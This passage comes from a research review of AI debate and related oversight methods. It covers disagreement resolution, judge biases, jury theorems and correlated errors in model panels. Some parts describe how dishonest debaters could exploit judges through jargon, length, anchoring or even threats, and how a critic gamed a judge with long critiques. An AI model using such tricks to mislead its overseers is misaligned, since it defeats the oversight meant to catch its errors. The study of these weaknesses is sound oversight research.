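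Their debates were also free-form: the debaters could argue however they liked, without the rules that make Alice split her claim into parts. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about that format. A poor result for free-form debate isn't direct evidence against the structured formats in the theorems.

Rebuttals also protect a correct answer from false criticism. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the proposer had few false criticisms to answer because the critics rarely invented faults. They mostly erred by accepting wrong solutions, especially on the logic puzzles. A critic trained to win might make many more false criticisms. In early trials for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic soon dominated by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. A word limit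 stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. One critique seems to be enough when the critic is honest and the flaw is easy to state, but nobody has shown that it is enough in other cases.

### Two experts who try to agree

Elasky and colleagues no longer required the critic to disagree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the contest altogether in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Their method draws on human mediation, in which a third party helps two people resolve a dispute instead of deciding who is right.

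Two expert models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, they go through up to five turns:

1. Each model reads the other's latest argument and looks for the *crux*, the particular premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
2. Each reconsiders how confident it is in the two answers.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They stop if they now agree.

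The judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. For example, two models may disagree about whether it is safe to take two medicines together. Through the exchange, they find that they agree that the first medicine blocks a certain enzyme, and differ only on whether the body needs this enzyme to break down the second. One model may then detect that it had confused the second medicine with a similar one, and change its answer.

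Jiang and colleagues used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, mostly on graduate-level science and other academic subjects. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers kept only questions that exactly one expert in the pair had answered correctly. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debate condition, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout.

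| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always believing the better expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, significant gains occurred only with the weaker judge, Gemma.

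The figure for debate is very poor, because exactly one expert was right and a judge who flipped a coin between their two answers would have scored 50%. Debate raised the judges' accuracy well above what they managed alone, but only because it narrowed the options to two. The arguments gave them no overall help in choosing between those two. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy after debate was between 33% and 44%, so the wrong side was winning most of these debates unless the judges sometimes picked an answer that neither expert had given.

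The back-and-forth of debate may partly explain the judges' lower scores. Judges who read five turns from each expert, written independently, scored 8 points higher than those who read a debate. A weak judge may lose track when two capable models answer each other, or models told to defend a position to the end may make a weak case sound better than it is. With GPT-4o and Claude, independent advice also beat disagreement resolution.

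### Why a stronger judge might prefer a debate

With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths, adding GPT-4 as a stronger judge. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with the two stronger groups. The reversal is tentative because the differences are small and come from a single pair of experts, but there is a simple reason to expect it.

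Under disagreement resolution, the experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time. When they did, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy was therefore almost entirely the experts' accuracy:

judge accuracy ≈ P(both experts end up right) + P(they still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right answer from two. In debate, the experts always still disagree, so the judge's accuracy is just *q*.

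Suppose the experts agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 36% of the time, and disagree the other 4%. A judge who can only guess (*q* = 0.5) scores 62% with disagreement resolution and 50% with debate. A better judge, with *q* = 0.7, scores 63% with disagreement resolution and 70% with debate. The judge's ability fully determines accuracy under debate but hardly affects it under disagreement resolution. In this example, debate is more accurate when *q* exceeds 0.625.

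Jiang and colleagues describe a weak judge as verifying the consensus, which they think is easier than deciding between two sophisticated arguments. A judge that accepts 605 out of 607 agreed answers, a large share of them wrong, isn't verifying much. The gain comes from the experts, and depends on whether they give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The study's counts of how often each model kept or changed its answer make it possible to calculate this:

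| Expert | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

The percentages are per turn. GPT-4o nearly always deferred to its partner, whether or not its own answer had been right, so its changes of mind carried almost no information. Kimi held on to right answers much more often than to wrong ones. This fits the finding that disagreement resolution did far better with GLM and Kimi than with GPT-4o and Claude. With GLM and Kimi, it beat always believing the better expert by almost 3 points. The judge wouldn't normally know which expert was better, so the method could be useful without beating that figure.

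Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and disagreement resolution would be similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. But disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable. In a debate, the honest side can't concede, so the judge at least hears the case against a lie. In disagreement resolution, the experts are supposed to agree and the judge accepts whatever they agree on, so a dishonest model only has to persuade its partner. GPT-4o gave up right answers 86% of the time even when nobody was trying to deceive it.

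## Judges with prior beliefs and weak spots for rhetoric

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini made mistakes because it accepted almost anything the experts agreed on. People may make mistakes for other reasons, such as already believing one of the answers or trusting whoever sounds most professional. A debater could correct such a mistake or exploit it.

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on their kind. *Random* errors are unrelated to how the debaters argue. In a quarter of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence, which could happen to either side. Suppose the true side loses 300 of 1,000 debates to such errors. It still wins 700, so training on the verdicts rewards truth more than twice as often as falsehood, and the errors average out over many debates.

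*Systematic* errors follow a pattern. If the judge gets those 300 debates wrong by believing whoever uses more technical terms, a debater can learn to use them, and further debates will only reinforce the habit. Kovařík and Carey compare this to finding a bug in the judge. They add that a debater might even try bribes or threats, which work if the judge believes them, even if the debater can't carry them out.

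Systematic errors fit into the earlier sum. With equally skilled debaters,

log-odds that the true side wins = *t* + *r* + *b*.

As before, *t* is the truth advantage. The effect of rhetoric, *r*, is positive if only the true side uses a rhetorical trick, negative if only the false side does, and zero if both use it equally well. The prior belief, *b*, is positive if the judge already leans towards the right answer and negative if the judge leans towards the wrong one. Debaters can cancel out each other's rhetoric, but a prior belief helps the same answer however they argue.

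### Judges who had already formed a view

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

Each judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, discussed the claim with AI advisers for three rounds, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the advisers, which could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The 121 claims were specific enough that sound general beliefs could still lead a judge to the wrong answer. Someone who trusts masks, for example, might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

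| Judges | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. They report that debate helped mainstream judges most, because its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 for sceptics. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Neither the sceptics' 4.7-point lead nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

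Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they gave up their beliefs too easily. When they started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, they switched to the wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. In debates, an opponent gave them a reason to keep it, and they abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of all debates, compared with 22.9% of all consultancies.

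Compared with consultancy, where judges hear from a single adviser, debate mainly protected correct answers rather than correcting firmly held mistakes. Among judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, a third changed to the right one after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. Among equally confident judges who started out right, 13% ended up wrong after a debate and 27% after consultancy.

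The researchers measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges began slightly worse, at about 0.27. Debate improved their score to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it to 0.335. But debate didn't eliminate overconfidence, since mainstream judges who stuck with a wrong answer became about 10 points more confident after a debate, and 20 points more after consultancy.

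The comparison with consultancy probably overstates the benefit of debate. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first and then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The sceptics also began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so the study barely tested people whose beliefs make them wrong about most questions. Debate did help the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, many of whom began with a mistaken belief.

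Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate the human judges, using their demographic details and beliefs. After debates in which the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. But the simulated judges did not imitate individuals well. After debates, they agreed with the person they were imitating 66% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a persona. If one judge is right 78.5% of the time and another about 70%, they would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

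Only AI judges assessed the study's climate claims. Their accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, and debate gave steadier results. We can't infer from these results how people with strong views about the climate would judge the claims.

### Four ways to sway a verdict

Liu and colleagues tested rhetoric more directly. For each of four detective stories, including the stolen necklace, they generated an ordinary debate. They then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to use a device that might sway the judge, and left the other side's speeches alone. There were four devices:

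- *Anchoring:* The debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening, such as Colonel Barrow's large pockets, and weighs everything else against it.
- *Fallacies:* The debater relies on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations.
- *Jargon:* The debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language. The pockets might become "a means of concealment with high probative value".
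- *Length:* The debater adds another reason for the accusation, along with supporting facts.

The researchers gave each device to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, with two versions of each. Including the four ordinary debates, there were 68 debates, and each of 369 people judged one.

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that side used a rhetorical device, and 49.7% of the time when the other side did. On average, a device moved verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points, which is half of this difference. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

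In the ordinary debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with these debates, the first speaker did about four points worse when using a device, while the second speaker did 21 points better. The figure of 8.6 is the average of these two changes. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so this lopsided result may be due to chance. Each story also kept the same speaking order, so the judges' apparent preference for the first speaker may be a preference for particular suspects.

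### How much is 8.6 points?

No single device had a statistically significant effect. Length moved verdicts by 11.1 points, anchoring by 9.2, jargon by 7.2 and fallacies by 7.1, but only about 75 people judged each device, so an effect had to exceed roughly 11 points to be significant. The results support a claim about the devices as a group. They don't show that any one device is harmless, or that length works best, since chance could easily explain the differences between the four estimates. The longer speech also contained an extra relevant reason, which a sensible judge might give some weight, so length was not purely a rhetorical trick.

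The researchers also screened the debates by having six language models judge each one before any person saw it. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. In one of the necklace debates they kept, making the argument against Fiona longer raised the number of models that picked her from two to five.

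An unscreened attempt at jargon or anchoring would probably move people by less than 8.6 points, so the figure is likely too high for a debater that happens to use some jargon. But it may be too low for a debater that is trying to exploit the judge, because such a debater can also discard its failures, as debaters do with best-of-N, and could choose its speeches using a model of the actual judge.

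In log-odds, the effect of a device was about 0.37. The truth advantage in Khan and colleagues' debates between identical copies was about 1.15, enough for the true side to win 76% of the time. Adding the two together gives a rough idea of the danger, although the tasks and judges were different:

| Who uses the device | True side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither side, or both equally well | 76% |
| Only the true side | 82% |
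| Only the false side | 69% |

If a coin flip decided which side used a rhetorical device, average accuracy would hardly change. Accuracy would suffer if the device suited false answers better, or if the side defending the false answer used it more because it had less evidence to present. Liu and colleagues gave the devices to both sides equally often and told the models to use them, so their experiment doesn't show how often debaters would choose them.

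These judges were right only about 51% of the time in ordinary debates, so there was little room for devices to lower their accuracy. They did about equally well in debates with devices. Their accuracy was low partly because the researchers chose hard cases, in which readers of the story had most often blamed the innocent suspect. In a story about a missing briefcase, only 29% of judges were right. Random errors alone would have left them near 50%, so the judges must have shared a mistake. Confidence didn't indicate accuracy either, since the 107 judges who felt surest were right less than half the time.

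### Looking for reasons to agree

Judges can also pick up a belief from the AI system they are supposed to check. After hearing its answer, they may show *confirmation bias*, looking for facts that support the answer and overlooking those that don't. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that seemed to show people supervising a model well. People who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone.

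Recchia and colleagues suggest that the results on the exam questions in that experiment arose because people answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. Suppose each question has four options. A person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person scores 55% and the model 70%. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, they score 82% without evaluating any of its arguments. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores 70%, the same as the model alone.

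The transcripts fit this explanation. People who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6, and those who sent none did best. But people probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that they used the strategy. The strategy also can't explain the improvement on the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that nobody had time to read in full.

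In a pilot, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-option questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who chatted with it were right only 69% of the time. When people also read an argument for each answer, they scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score, so they did no better than if they had copied its answers.

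In the main experiment, which gave people more time, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Freelancers scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

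After doing their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. A search can mislead someone who weighs evidence correctly, but on average it should make them less confident in a wrong answer. The freelancers' confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value. When they found nothing against the answer, many seem to have treated that as support for it. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

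This experiment had no debate. An opponent with a reason to look for contrary evidence might have helped, but only if the judge took in what the opponent found. Kenton and colleagues read 12 formal-logic debates that their strongest AI judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

### Can judges be protected?

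Liu and colleagues suggest a rubric that would make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before choosing a side. They note that checklists have made different courtroom judges' decisions more alike. That should reduce random error, but judges who share a bias can all apply a checklist consistently and still be wrong.

There is little evidence on rubrics in AI debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI judges had detailed criteria and instructions to ignore speaking style and rhetoric. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The debates had no known correct answers, so nobody could check whether the criteria had made the jury more accurate.

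Liu and colleagues used a rubric to control the quality of their debates. An AI model scored each side on clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct, and a debate passed only if both sides scored at least 27 out of 30. All 16 debates with deliberate fallacies passed. The model may still have noticed the fallacies, because full marks on the other five criteria could make up for a score as low as 2 out of 5 for argumentation.

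A stricter rule would tell judges to consider only the evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. The researchers warn that differences between the stories may explain part of this gap. Of the 56 judges who relied on physical evidence, 34 had judged the necklace case, where the heel marks pointed to the culprit. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% compared with 76%). Only three judges relied on it in the other two stories combined.

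Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the devices either, since in 31 of 45 cases they sided with the debater who used one. Someone would also have to decide what counts as physical evidence. The colonel's pockets are as physical as the heel marks, but the researchers classed the argument about the pockets as one about his opportunity to steal the necklace.

An evidence-only rule has better support when a program can verify the evidence, since Khan and colleagues' AI judge did best with quotations alone, but many disputes have no quotations that a program can check.

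Liu and colleagues' judges followed a rhetorical device just as often when they were familiar with it. People who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% compared with 58%). These findings cast some doubt on whether training judges to recognise rhetoric would help, but they are based on people's ratings of their own experience, not on the results of a training course.

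After the verdict, the researchers asked judges which side had seemed biased. The 30% who correctly named the side using the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. They may have noticed the device and resisted it, or they may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. They were no more accurate than the other judges, at 52% compared with 51%. The true side used the devices as often as the false side did, so a judge who penalised rhetoric would have penalised the true side as often as the false one.

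Practice with feedback has worked better. It helped both Anthropic's AI judge and the people who learned the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. Without it, a judge may not even use the help of an opposing debater. Elasky and colleagues reviewed wrong verdicts by their gpt-oss judge and found that it had checked something for itself in 35% of the consultancies but in none of the debates. However, feedback requires known answers, and developers most need debate for questions whose answers nobody knows.

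Liu and colleagues also recommend modelling judges' biases so that developers could correct for them. If a rhetorical device adds 0.37 to one side's log-odds, a developer could subtract 0.37. But the 95% interval for that number runs from 0.13 to 0.60, and a debater could switch to a device that nobody has measured.

Prior beliefs are easier to measure than weak spots for rhetoric, because researchers can ask judges what they believe before the debate, as Rahman and colleagues did. If judges who began on opposite sides move towards the same answer, their prior beliefs can't explain the movement, but a shared weakness for jargon still could.

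## Whether a panel judges better than one person or model

If a single judge may have a weakness for jargon, a developer could ask several judges and take the majority verdict. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this helps. Suppose that each of *n* judges, with *n* odd, has the same probability *p* of being right, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

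P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*, so each term is the chance that exactly *k* judges are right. For seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance is 29% for exactly four, 26% for five, 13% for six and 3% for all seven. The majority is therefore right 71% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right 98% of the time.

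According to Condorcet's *jury theorem*, the accuracy of a majority vote climbs towards 100% as the panel grows if each judge is right more than half the time, and falls towards zero if each is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 45% of the time, for example, a majority of seven is right 39% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' story about the missing briefcase, only 29% of judges were right. A majority of seven such judges would be right about 11% of the time.

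Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who vote in secret and never confer can still make the same mistakes, because they have the same evidence, use the same concepts and may sit in the same noisy room. The judges of a debate all read the same speeches. Suppose 80% of debates are clear, and each judge is right about 70% of those, while the other 20% are misleading, and each judge is right about only 20% of those. The average judge is then right 60% of the time, and a panel of seven is right 71% of the time. But a panel of a thousand is right only 80% of the time, because it gets nearly every misleading debate wrong.

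If we apply the theorem to one debate at a time, the judges' remaining errors are independent. But we can then no longer assume that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, because in a misleading debate they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata nevertheless made a theoretical case for juries in 2026. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. For example, if one of three judges falls for jargon, another for length and the third for neither, neither trick wins a majority, but jargon would still win if all three fell for it. Voudouris and colleagues left open how far to trust judges' confidence, how diversity affects a jury, whether jurors should talk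 to each other, and whether to mix people with models. Carro and colleagues' experiments give some first evidence on all four questions.

### Ten technical topics

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country had only funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

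Each person first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. The person then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three speeches each of up to 100 words.

In the supersonic debate, the true side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The false side argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can dismiss that argument at once. Other judges have to choose between two confident claims, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

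| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Of the 23 people in the first row who changed their answer, 19 moved to the right one. This is unlikely to be chance, so the debates probably did move people towards the right answer. But only 57.6% of the 92 judges were right after reading a debate, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so we can't be sure that they did better than guessing.

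Accuracy started below 50% because only 20.0% of the judges with a false general belief chose the right statement before the debate. Afterward, 44.4% of them did. Judges with a true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and judges with a false belief remained wrong more often than right in every human experiment. A panel of such judges deciding by majority would therefore do worse than one of them.

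The second row tests whether people learned something about the topic or only about the disputed statement. After the supersonic debate, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The result, 58.4%, was not significantly better than chance, though Carro and colleagues think the benefit of debate carried over, and it may have.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after debate. After a debate, more confident judges were somewhat more likely to be right. In the debate and group-discussion experiments together, 61% of all judges were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was 75 or more. In Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment with detective stories, by contrast, the most confident judges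 were right less than half the time.

### Three votes instead of one

The study's best human results come from simulated votes. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then calculated what each group would have decided. They did this once with equal votes and once with more weight given to more confident judges.

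| Method | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% (31 groups) | 62.5% (45 groups) |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% (33 groups) | 65.3% (47 groups) |

Both gains were statistically significant. After debate, the two methods differed by only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence about whether weighting helps.

The gain of 19 points also looks larger because the researchers counted groups instead of individuals. Among the 216 people, the share who were right rose by only 13 points. Condorcet's formula explains the difference. A majority of three independent judges is less accurate than a single judge if each is right less than half the time, and more accurate if each is right more than half the time. When each judge improves from 45% to 58%, the majority therefore improves from 43% to 62%.

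Across the three experiments, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Voting by simple majority raised this by about four points and weighted voting by about seven, but both needed three times as many judges. The formula predicts 63% for three independent judges at this level, almost exactly what the simple majority achieved. People's errors may therefore have been fairly independent even though they had read the same debate, but 72 groups are too few to be sure.

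Voting didn't rescue groups that mostly held a false general belief. They went from 19.4% to 41.7%, which is again below one half.

### Talking it over

In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in online chat rooms. Each room had two to four judges and a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part, and the discussion lasted three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, although this gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Six people had changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence had risen from 66 to 71.

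Discussion with models didn't improve accuracy much more. Carro and colleagues placed 105 people in separate chats with two language models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the chat, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers conclude that voting is the best of their group methods. But they scored voting by the group's verdict and discussion by each person's own answer, and they didn't count the votes in a room after its discussion. The voting groups also included some people from the chat rooms, using the answers they gave before talking. The experiment suggests that a few minutes of discussion adds no reliable benefit to a debate on questions like these, but it can't show that voting beats discussion followed by a vote.

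### Model judges

The models posed a different problem because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Carro and colleagues therefore tested them both without assigned beliefs and with instructions to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. They assigned true and false beliefs equally often, so most of the starting figures with assigned beliefs are near 50%. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

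| Judge | As it was: before → after debate | With assigned beliefs: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
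| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

A judge who already knows about 90% of the answers can gain little accuracy from a debate but could lose quite a lot. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiments, by contrast, model judges started near 50% accuracy and had to get the facts from the debaters. Debate probably helps models most when it supplies information they lack.

The three small models at the bottom of the table were biased toward whichever side they read first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Much of their loss of accuracy therefore came from this bias. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant bias of this kind. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the loss occurred with or without an opponent.

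The results with assigned beliefs are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 judges assigned a false belief were right 16.7% of the time before a debate and 5.6% after it, so the debate seemed to reinforce their error. But they had been told to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. A model that keeps a false belief under those instructions may just be playing its role well. People with false beliefs, who were not playing a role, moved towards the truth.

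### Panels of models

The judges in all the model panels were each assigned a belief. In half of the three-judge panels, two judges had the true belief and one had the false belief, and the other half had the reverse. The seven-judge panels were split four to three in the same way. If every judge voted for its assigned belief, the panels would be right exactly half the time.

In the next table, *copies* means copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and *mixed* panels drew on five different models. As with the human judges, the figures for free discussion are based on individual judges, and the other figures are based on panels.

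| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| 3 copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 copies, must agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
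| 3 mixed, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

None of these panels gained significantly from the debate itself, and adding four judges didn't reliably improve the final result. The only statistically significant changes during discussion were the fall among copies that had to agree and the rise in the mixed panels of seven.

The fall happened in panels where most judges had the true belief, with accuracy dropping from 92.6% to 81.9%. Carro and colleagues attribute this to conformity. When copies had to agree, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. But the scoring also contributed. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 of the 386 panels. This rule could account for most of the net loss of 19 panels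 during discussion.

In free discussion, minority judges among the copies gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In mixed panels, they did the opposite:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

It seems premature to suggest, as Carro and colleagues do, that the first two rows could challenge the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. When the researchers tested a similar comparison with three copies, the difference was not statistically significant. These judges were also not debaters trying to expose each other, and the researchers say the copies may have held on to the false belief more firmly for some other reason, even though the instructions had the same form. The table does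 show fairly clearly that discussion can have opposite effects among seven copies and in a mixed panel of seven.

It is less clear why the mixed panels did better. The researchers had also given their judges personas with different religions, genders or politics, so either the models or the personas could be responsible. Some of the models were also better than Claude at abandoning a false belief after a debate. Part of the six-point gain in mixed panels of seven made up for a three-point loss during the debate. Nobody tested whether a simple vote among the same seven models would have worked as well. Even 64.3% is far below the 79% to 96% that the five models achieved after a debate without assigned beliefs.

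### Judges who make the same mistakes

Seven copies of one model are a poor substitute for seven people because they tend to go wrong on the same questions. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strong this tendency is. They had models decide which of two AI-written answers was better, asking the same model several times with some randomness in its output and taking the majority verdict. Their measure, the *error correlation* ρ, is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

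To predict how such a panel will do, Yang and colleagues let the probability of a correct vote vary from question to question. It follows a beta distribution, which has two parameters:

α = p × (1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1).

When ρ is small, every question has a probability close to the average, *p*. When ρ is near 1, the judges get almost every question either all right or all wrong. Applied to the earlier panel of seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, the formula gives these results:

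| Error correlation | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A correlation of 0.3 removes most of the benefit of using a panel. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.664 to 0.706 for judges from the MiniMax family. The formula typically predicted the panels' accuracy to within one percentage point, while predictions that assumed the judges were independent were typically off by about eight.

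The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the five votes had been independent, their majority would have been right only 43% of the time, because each vote was more likely to be wrong than right. So correlation between votes can also keep a panel of bad judges from being less accurate than a single one.

Panels that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. Different developers train on much of the same text, and all the judges in this experiment had the same instructions, so models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

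A panel gains little when its judges make the same mistakes, and this is easiest to see when the judges are good. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models could judge whether two other models had answered maths, science and general reasoning problems correctly. The judges were given the reference answers. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 points, or about 39 verdicts out of 64,824. If three judges who were each right 89% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right almost 97% of the time.

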